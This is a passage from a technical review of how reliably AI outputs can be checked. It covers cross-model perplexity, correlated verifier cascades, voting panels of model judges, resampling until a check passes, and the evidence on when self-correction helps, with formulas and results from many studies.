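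The results on mixed pairs are tentative. Song is the only author, and no raw model output survives from the same-model reviews, so nobody can fully verify those records. Claude's three sets of new-session reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the set with 56. Across the sets, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The material was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main set were in English, so the program that matched Korean key words may have undercounted Claude's findings.

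Claude also knew the correct version when it planted each mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a mistake it believed to be true. Jin and colleagues tested errors that the models had really made, so their study is better evidence on that point, although their models were much smaller.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

A second model can signal a likely error without writing a review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a verifier read the question and the generator's answer, then record the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. They combine these probabilities into a measure of surprise called cross-model perplexity, where T is the number of tokens in the answer:

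perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(token)]

For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the verifier model assigns to that answer. In the paper's example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model, acting as the verifier, assigns that date a low probability. If Qwen gave "1942" a probability of 0.02, the perplexity would be 50. If it gave the correct answer, "1941", a probability of 0.8, the perplexity of that answer would be 1.25. The system flags answers with high perplexity. The verifier only has to read the answer once, which takes far less compute than writing out a judgement.

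This signal can catch confident errors that the generator's own uncertainty misses. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the generator's own uncertainty. The difference was clearest with OLMo-7B as the generator and Qwen-7B as the verifier, where the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. The verifier doesn't need to be much stronger than the generator, since the difference in ability between the two models had almost no relation to how well the signal worked on MMLU.

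Results were less consistent on other tasks. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting text, its own perplexity detected errors better (AUC 0.89) than Qwen-7B's did (0.77). On grade-school arithmetic, the selected results for cross-model perplexity were AUCs of 0.65 to 0.70. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

Comparing two models' answers also fails to catch a falsehood that both have learned. Song cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and others. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Correlated errors also limit what a company can gain from a panel or chain of verifiers.

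### Judgements without an answer key

These experiments all had known answers or errors, but many decisions have neither. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

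Even the experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

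The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and all of them were within the range that guessing could produce, about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with research quality. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although they were told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals came from the same prompt.

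A model that disagrees with these labels isn't necessarily wrong, because each label records one researcher's opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts experts' fairly quick judgements, but it can't show which proposals would have led to better research.

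## Do more checks, or more attempts, make the final answer reliable?

Extra checks and attempts usually help less than simple arithmetic suggests, because the errors that get past one check are often the ones most likely to get past the next. A company can require an answer to pass several checks, have a panel of models vote on it, or generate new answers until one passes. The reliability of all three designs depends on whether the checks miss the same errors.

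### Checks in series

Suppose a system shows an answer only if every one of k checks accepts it. Assume for now that the checks never reject a correct answer, so β is 1. A share p of the outputs is correct and passes. The rest are wrong, and if each check independently lets through a share α of them, k checks together let through αᵏ. The reliability r, meaning the share of passed answers that are correct, is then

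r = p / [p + (1 − p)αᵏ]

If half of the outputs are correct before checking and each check misses 30% of errors, five checks give a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.3⁵), or 99.8%.

This calculation treats every wrong answer as equally hard to catch. Suppose a check accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers only 10% of the time, and the other 50 half of the time. The first check still lets through 30 wrong answers on average, 5 easy ones and 25 hard ones. A second check leaves 13, rather than the 9 it would leave if all wrong answers were alike, because most of those that reach it are hard to catch. After a third check, about 6 remain rather than about 3.

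*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* turns this into a general formula by replacing αᵏ with m, the average of αᵏ over all the generator's wrong answers:

r = p / [p + (1 − p)m]

The size of m depends on how much α varies between errors. The paper measures this variation as the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer. The correlation is 0 if all errors have the same α, and 1 if the checks always catch some errors and never catch the others. The table shows the paper's main example, in which p is 0.5 and the average α and the correlation are both 0.3. The last column follows from the same formula.

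| Number of checks | Reliability if checks were independent | Reliability with correlation | Share of remaining errors that the last check stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 70% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 14% |

The tenth check stops few errors, though it is no worse than the first, because it is applied only to those that nine similar checks have already accepted. With five checks, errors are 20 times as common as they would be if the checks were independent, and with ten they are about 3,000 times as common. Each independent check would cut the errors by the same factor, but in the correlated example, even doubling a large number of checks cuts them only by a factor of about three.

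If some errors pass every check, adding checks can raise reliability only up to a limit. As the number of checks grows, m falls towards the share of errors that every check accepts. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time and a tenth of its errors pass every check. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones pass however many checks the company adds, so reliability can't exceed 900/910, or 98.9%.

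A company can estimate the correlation by running a check only twice on each of a sample of its generator's wrong answers. Finding the ceiling on reliability takes far more runs per answer. In the paper's simulations, one system's check always accepted a tenth of the errors, and another's accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. If half of the outputs are initially correct, the first system can never exceed 91% reliability, while the second can approach 100%. Five verdicts per error were not enough to tell the two systems apart, but 50 were.

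The paper tested this theory only on simulated data. In one test, it fitted the theory's model to eight verdicts on each simulated error and predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, when the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the estimation method works if the theory's assumptions hold, but not how strongly real checks are correlated. The theory also treats the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one AI model better than a mixture of models, tests and database lookups.

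### When further checks do harm

Real checks also reject some correct answers, and a series of them can reject most of the correct ones. A new check makes the accepted answers more reliable only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining errors. If it accepts a smaller share, reliability falls.

In the paper's second example, half of the outputs are again correct, and a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Both rates vary from answer to answer. Some errors pass nearly every time, while few correct answers do. Reliability rises to 69.0% after one check and peaks at 78.7% after five. The fifth check barely helps because it accepts 75% of the remaining correct answers and 74% of the remaining errors. The sixth accepts 76% of the remaining correct answers and 78% of the remaining errors, so reliability starts to fall.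 After twenty checks it is 62%, whereas the calculation that treats the checks as independent gives almost 100%.

A bank that kept adding checks to such a system would withhold most of its correct answers well before reliability peaked and the answers it showed started getting worse. In this example, only 18% of the correct answers survive five checks, and about 1% survive twenty.

### Panels that vote

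A panel follows the majority, so one mistaken judge can't block a correct answer. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 89.6% of the time. With more judges, the figure approaches 100%. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), fails if the judges tend to be wrong about the same things.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often that happens with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the correct label for each was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average was 0.391. A standard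 formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average.

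The panel also performed little or no better than its best member. The table includes two more sets of items with human labels, as well as RewardBench, on which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. The last column gives the accuracy Kohli calculated for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates.

| Items | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
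|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to know which judge was best. A company without a labelled sample might pick the wrong one. Some of the sentences are also ambiguous, so a judge can be marked wrong for agreeing with a minority of readers. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

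Even a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes. Kohli also tried giving more weight to more accurate judges and estimating each judge's habits from the pattern of votes. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent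 judges.

A panel can still be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that checks statements about products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Its 21 judges are seven models with three different prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. On 12,726 products, its majority verdict was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

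The labelling method favours the panel. Each item came with a label from the program that generated it. The researchers accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of items, and an expert decided the rest. From an audit of 400 accepted labels, the researchers estimate that 2.4% of all accepted labels are wrong, or about 2.1% of all items. The panel got credit for agreeing with those wrong labels, so its true accuracy is probably closer to 93%. A single judge that disagreed with them lost credit, perhaps wrongly. If the best judge was right on all of those items, its true accuracy would be about 94%, so the panel's lead is uncertain.

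The Amazon study gives clearer evidence that a panel of judges works better with different models than with reworded prompts for one model. Three different models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. Errors were more correlated between prompts for the same model (0.53) than between models (0.34).

The number of effective votes doesn't predict a panel's accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The ten open judges in the table are five small models with two prompts each. The frontier judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel combines the frontier judges with three Gemini models and the five small models.

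| Panel | Effective votes | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open judges | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Three frontier judges | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges came from three companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They still formed the most accurate panel because each was rarely wrong. The ten open judges had more than twice as many effective votes but did far worse, partly because their frequent ties were counted as errors. On a second set of 300 pairs, which tested judgements about safety, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges.

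A company therefore needs to know how accurate its judges are and how much their errors overlap. In a simple majority vote, weaker judges can outvote a much better one when it is right. Kohli found that removing a judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases.

### Trying again until an answer passes

Resampling means generating another answer whenever the check rejects one. It makes the system more likely to return an answer, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

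To see why, take a single question and suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of being right. An attempt produces a correct answer that passes with probability pβ, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)α. Otherwise the check rejects it, with a probability that we can call f. The customer sees the nth attempt only if the check rejected the n − 1 attempts before it, so both probabilities are multiplied by fⁿ⁻¹. The accuracy of an answer accepted on the nth attempt is

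fⁿ⁻¹pβ / [fⁿ⁻¹pβ + fⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)α] = pβ / [pβ + (1 − p)α]

The factor fⁿ⁻¹ cancels, so the accuracy is the same on every attempt.

In the bank example from the start of the report, 855 right and 10 wrong answers out of 1,000 pass the check, which rejects the other 135. If the generator tries those 135 questions again with the same 95% chance of getting each one right, about 115 more right answers and 1 more wrong one pass. Retrying lets the bank answer 981 questions instead of 865, but the share of those answers that are wrong stays at 1.2%.

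In practice, accuracy usually falls with each attempt because questions differ in difficulty. The generator answers the easy ones within a few tries, so the remaining questions are mostly hard. In the extreme case, the generator always answers a question incorrectly, so any answer that passes the check is wrong. If the check judges each attempt independently and accepts 20% of wrong answers, it has an 89% chance of accepting one within ten attempts.

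*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR) studied this effect with short programming tasks. It used the tasks' original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to decide whether a program was really correct. In one task, code that wrongly cut off decimals passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

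Their figures for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, show how the results change from one attempt to the next. They class 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The original tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, those rates give the following results:

| Attempt | Tasks still unanswered | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
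|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

From the third attempt on, the system accepts more wrong programs than correct ones. With unlimited attempts, it would accept a program for every task, and 72% of those programs would be correct.

The right number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, this system should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm, it should stop after one. At ten times, even the first attempt does more harm than good, so the system should not try at all.

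The measured results follow the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per task from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. When errors did little harm, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their accepted programs got worse only slowly as attempts increased. The researchers could not explain that difference.

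They also found that a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. This limits how much a company can save by retrying a cheap model. If a stronger model's first attempt is right more often than the cheap model's accepted answers, no number of retries will make the cheap model as accurate. For this reason, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. All of these models are old, and the study covers only code with tests written by people, but the algebra applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers.

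The limit disappears when α is zero, as it is for a proof checker such as Lean's kernel. A model can then make thousands of attempts without raising the risk that the checker accepts a faulty proof, although the formal statement may still differ from the intended one.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

The most useful extra check is one that catches what the existing checks miss. In the system with a ceiling of 98.9%, a tenth of errors always pass. If a second type of check also misses a tenth of errors, but which ones it misses is unrelated to which ones the existing checks miss, only one error in 100 always gets past both, and the ceiling rises to 99.9%. If it misses the same errors as the existing checks, the ceiling stays at 98.9%.

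Running code and reading it are two checks with different weaknesses. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, had a 32-billion-parameter model write 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems. At least one of the 26 was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so the difficulty lay in picking it out. The researchers tried two ways of choosing a patch:

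- **Tests.** A second model wrote tests, and the system chose the patch that passed the most. This often failed to separate good patches from bad ones.
- **A trained judge.** Another model read each patch and the record of how the generator had produced it, then estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could separate the patches better, but the generator's explanations and style influenced its scores.

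Each method alone levelled off at about 42% to 43% of tasks solved, however many patches it could choose from. Using both raised the figure to 51%. At least one patch was correct for 64.4% of tasks, so the combined check often chose a wrong patch when a correct one was available.

A different kind of evidence can make a panel more accurate even when the number of effective votes barely changes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged 3,241 short programs without running them, and the majority was right 82.4% of the time. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running a fifth of each task's tests. The number of effective votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose to 84.3%.

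The gain came entirely from programs on which the judges had split four to three, since replacing one vote can't reverse a larger majority. These were 16.2% of all programs, and accuracy on them rose by 11 points. When the tests alone decided every four-to-three split, overall accuracy reached 85.6%. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.7 had found a correct formula for counting the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. Four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them because of a mistake in its own derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the verdict.

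The panel was the weak part of that system. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best single judge 87.2%, so a company with either would have done better without a vote. The tests could never reject a correct program, an advantage they would not have in practice. Shu counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests, and the check used a fifth of that set.

Two model-based checks can also differ in what they catch if they look for different things. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model calls then check each step. On 95 proofs with planted errors, this method caught 94.7%, compared with 83.2% for judges that read the whole proof at once. The advantage was largest for unstated assumptions (90.6% against 62.5%) and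 absent for arithmetic mistakes.

On 185 expert-level questions, the step-by-step method approved 105 answers, of which 91.4% were correct. Judges that read whole solutions did about as well when they approved a similar number, but mostly let through different errors. The overlap (errors two methods shared divided by all the errors either made) was between 0.14 and 0.36. These overlap figures are based on very few errors, since only nine of the 105 approved answers were wrong.

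A second check can also recover correct answers that the first one rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares ways of marking answers to mathematics problems. A fixed rule rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some correct ones. In the paper's combined design, a model rechecks only the answers the rule rejects. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes rechecking accepted answers instead, for panels that judge facts from memory. When the judges are likely to share a false belief, the system checks the answers they accept against sources.

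Checks with different weaknesses should also be run independently of each other. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) combines tests with a model's judgement to choose between computer chip designs. The tests miss the same faults every time, while the model's judgements vary even between designs that behave identically. Giving the model the test results made it less accurate because it relied too heavily on those results. The final system therefore has the model judge the designs without the test results, and combines the two only when choosing a design.

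## Does a correction pass improve answers?

A correction pass, in which a model revises a draft answer, usually helps if the model receives new, accurate information about what is wrong. If the model only rereads its draft, it tends to spoil some right answers while fixing wrong ones. The more accurate the drafts already are, the more likely the pass is to spoil more answers than it fixes.

### Finding, locating and repairing an error

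To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to detect that it is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. In the earlier example, the bank's assistant answers $125 when the right total is $130. It would have to detect that the total is wrong, trace the error to a missing transfer fee and add $5. It could also correct the answer without detecting or locating the mistake, if it solved the whole problem again and happened to get it right.

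Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without new information. The model is given only the question, its own draft and an instruction such as "check your answer". With outside feedback, it is also given information from another source, such as a failed test, a line from a fee list or a calculator's result.

### The break-even point

A correction pass can change an answer in either direction. Let c be the share of wrong answers that it fixes and h the share of right answers that it spoils. If p is the accuracy before the pass, then

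new accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

Suppose the bank's assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a correction pass fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. It fixes 20 answers and spoils 27, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.3%. Accuracy falls despite the higher fix rate because the assistant started with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The pass helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means (1 − p)c > ph, or

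c > h × p / (1 − p)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the multiplier p/(1 − p) grows quickly as the generator improves. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

| Accuracy before the pass (p) | Share of errors it must fix to break even, if it spoils 3% of right answers | Spoilage that would cancel out fixing every error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 27% | 11% |
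| 95% | 57% | 5.3% |
| 99% | Impossible | 1.0% |

Repeating the pass doesn't solve this problem. If c and h stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards c/(c + h), which is also the starting accuracy at which the pass breaks even. With the bank's figures, that limit is 0.20/0.23, or 87%, so a generator that starts at 60% improves towards it, while one that starts at 90% gets worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the same levelling-off and shows that accuracy can exceed the limit if an outside judge protects answers that are already right.

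Unreliable outside material can also do harm. Reitich gave a small model, Llama 3.2, worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems from a weaker model, Mistral. Llama fixed 32 of its own 81 errors but spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 of its own answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

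### The early debate

In 2023, several groups reported large gains from having models criticise and rewrite their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the improvement to the way those groups had run their experiments:

- **Answer keys.** Some experiments stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the key, so a right answer could never be spoiled. With this help, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% on 200 grade-school arithmetic problems. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.
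- **Weak first prompts.** In one writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% at once, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.
- **Extra computation.** Several copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0% on arithmetic using nine responses. A simple majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%.

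GPT-4's arithmetic results show that a correction pass has little room to improve a strong model's answers. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, and after the first round of correction it had 183 right. Reitich calculates that it must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, depending on how many of the nine it fixed.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research on self-correction, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to give itself feedback works on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that are easy to check. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training. They concluded that the main difficulty was producing good feedback, since models could often use it when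 they had it.

### Why later studies disagree

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven question sets. One intrinsic method, Chain-of-Verification, has a model write and answer questions that test its own draft. It raised the models' average accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on grade-school arithmetic and 18.9 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

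But average accuracy on GPQA before correction was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options. The first prompt may have produced answers that were unusable as well as wrong, and a second pass could improve those without being good at finding mistakes. Correction also didn't help in every case. The Reflexion method lost 18.8 points on arithmetic when Tie and colleagues ran it without the outside tools it was designed for, and gained 3.4 points with them.

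In the benchmark's results, the gain from correction depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, Chain-of-Verification fixed 31.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of right ones. The model's accuracy before correction was 32.3%, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 points. The method did better on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it fixed 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. But the model started at 88.3%, so the gain is only about 0.2 points.

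The effect of a correction pass also depends on the kind of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models revise their answers without outside feedback. The SAT tasks are logic puzzles in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds. A solution may be hard to find, but the model can check it one condition at a time. BBEH is a set of reasoning problems and HLE is a set of expert-level questions, both in multiple-choice form here. The table converts the published results for two of the models into c and h.

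| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (h) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

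On the expert questions, Claude Haiku changed about three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers initially. Many of those were probably lucky guesses. On the logic puzzles, neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one, so correction helped even Gemini, which started at 97% accuracy. Intrinsic correction can therefore help an accurate model, but mainly when it can check an answer without solving the problem again.

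Other studies disagree because they measure c alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. Tsui placed an error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" compares the two:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

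A model that recovers 80% of the time from a user's error but 28% of the time from the same error in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. The models had not made these errors themselves, which limits what the result shows. When Tsui took mistakes that models really had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the rest. Moving an answer into a new message can therefore help a little, but models still tend to accept their own errors even when nobody tells them who wrote the answer, as described earlier.

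In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that weaker models fixed a larger share of their own errors. Three older models attempted 500 arithmetic problems, then retried the ones they got wrong. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 errors (26.8%), Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29.1%) and the much more accurate DeepSeek-Chat 5 of 30 (16.7%). Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones make arithmetic mistakes. That would fit the earlier finding that strong generators' errors are harder for a verifier to catch. But with only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, so the difference could be chance. The evidence about how deep the errors were is also weak, because the models classified their own errors.

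Li measured separately how often models recognised their errors and how often they fixed them. Claude recognised only 10% of its errors but fixed 29%, so it must have fixed many by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and fixed 27%. Both models became worse at correction when first asked to point to the faulty step, probably because they often pointed to the wrong one. Li writes that this request hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed 8 errors with it and 5 without.

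Neither Li nor Tsui's main experiments included right answers, so they can't show whether a correction pass would raise accuracy overall. DeepSeek's five repairs would bring no net gain if the same pass spoiled five of its 470 right answers, about 1%. For GPT-3.5, the pass would have to spoil almost 14% of the right answers to cancel out its 45 repairs.

### Models trained to revise

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, make corrections as part of the first answer rather than in a separate pass. Their working often contains words such as "Wait" or "However", followed by a second attempt at a step. Tsui found that such words are almost absent from the examples used to train ordinary chatbots but common in those used to train reasoning models. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had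 little or no blind spot to begin with.

A single word could produce much of the same effect. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot of the ordinary models shrank by 89%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, about level with the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the related reasoning model. The models evidently had abilities they were not using. But in these tests the word always followed a wrong answer, and adding it to every answer would also prompt the model to reconsider correct ones.

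A model that already revises as it works has less to gain from another pass. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for most of their reasoning models, and the correction took longer. Training a model to revise more often doesn't reliably help either. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some methods that produced a lot of self-correction had lower final accuracy than methods that produced less. Stav and colleagues saw an extreme case in a word game, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell.

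### Acting on exact feedback

A correction can fail because the feedback is poor or because the model responds to it poorly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by making the feedback complete and correct. They gave 19 models writing tasks whose requirements a program can check. Of these tasks, 480 asked for an exact number of words, 480 asked for particular words in particular places, and 480 combined a sentence count with banned words or limits on sentence length.

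After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault. For the length tasks, it gave the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. A model could revise up to eight times and succeeded if any draft met all the requirements.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
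| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other small models when all four revised the same drafts for length, so the quality of the first drafts didn't fully explain the differences between models. Size didn't explain them either, since Llama did better than a Qwen model four times as large.

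Weaker models often got stuck. In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task, the model exactly repeated one of its earlier drafts. When this happened, Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. On the length tasks, this made Llama's next draft 42 percentage points more likely to be new, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 22%.

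The strongest models can almost always correct a draft when given exact feedback about a simple constraint, such as a word count, which a program can check in any draft. Factual answers are harder to correct because a program can't always tell whether a statement is true.

### Where the feedback comes from

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measured error detection and error repair separately for facts about chemical compounds. Four models answered more than 500 questions. Software picked out each checkable value and compared it with a scientific database. If the two differed, the software gave the model the database value and asked it to revise its answer.

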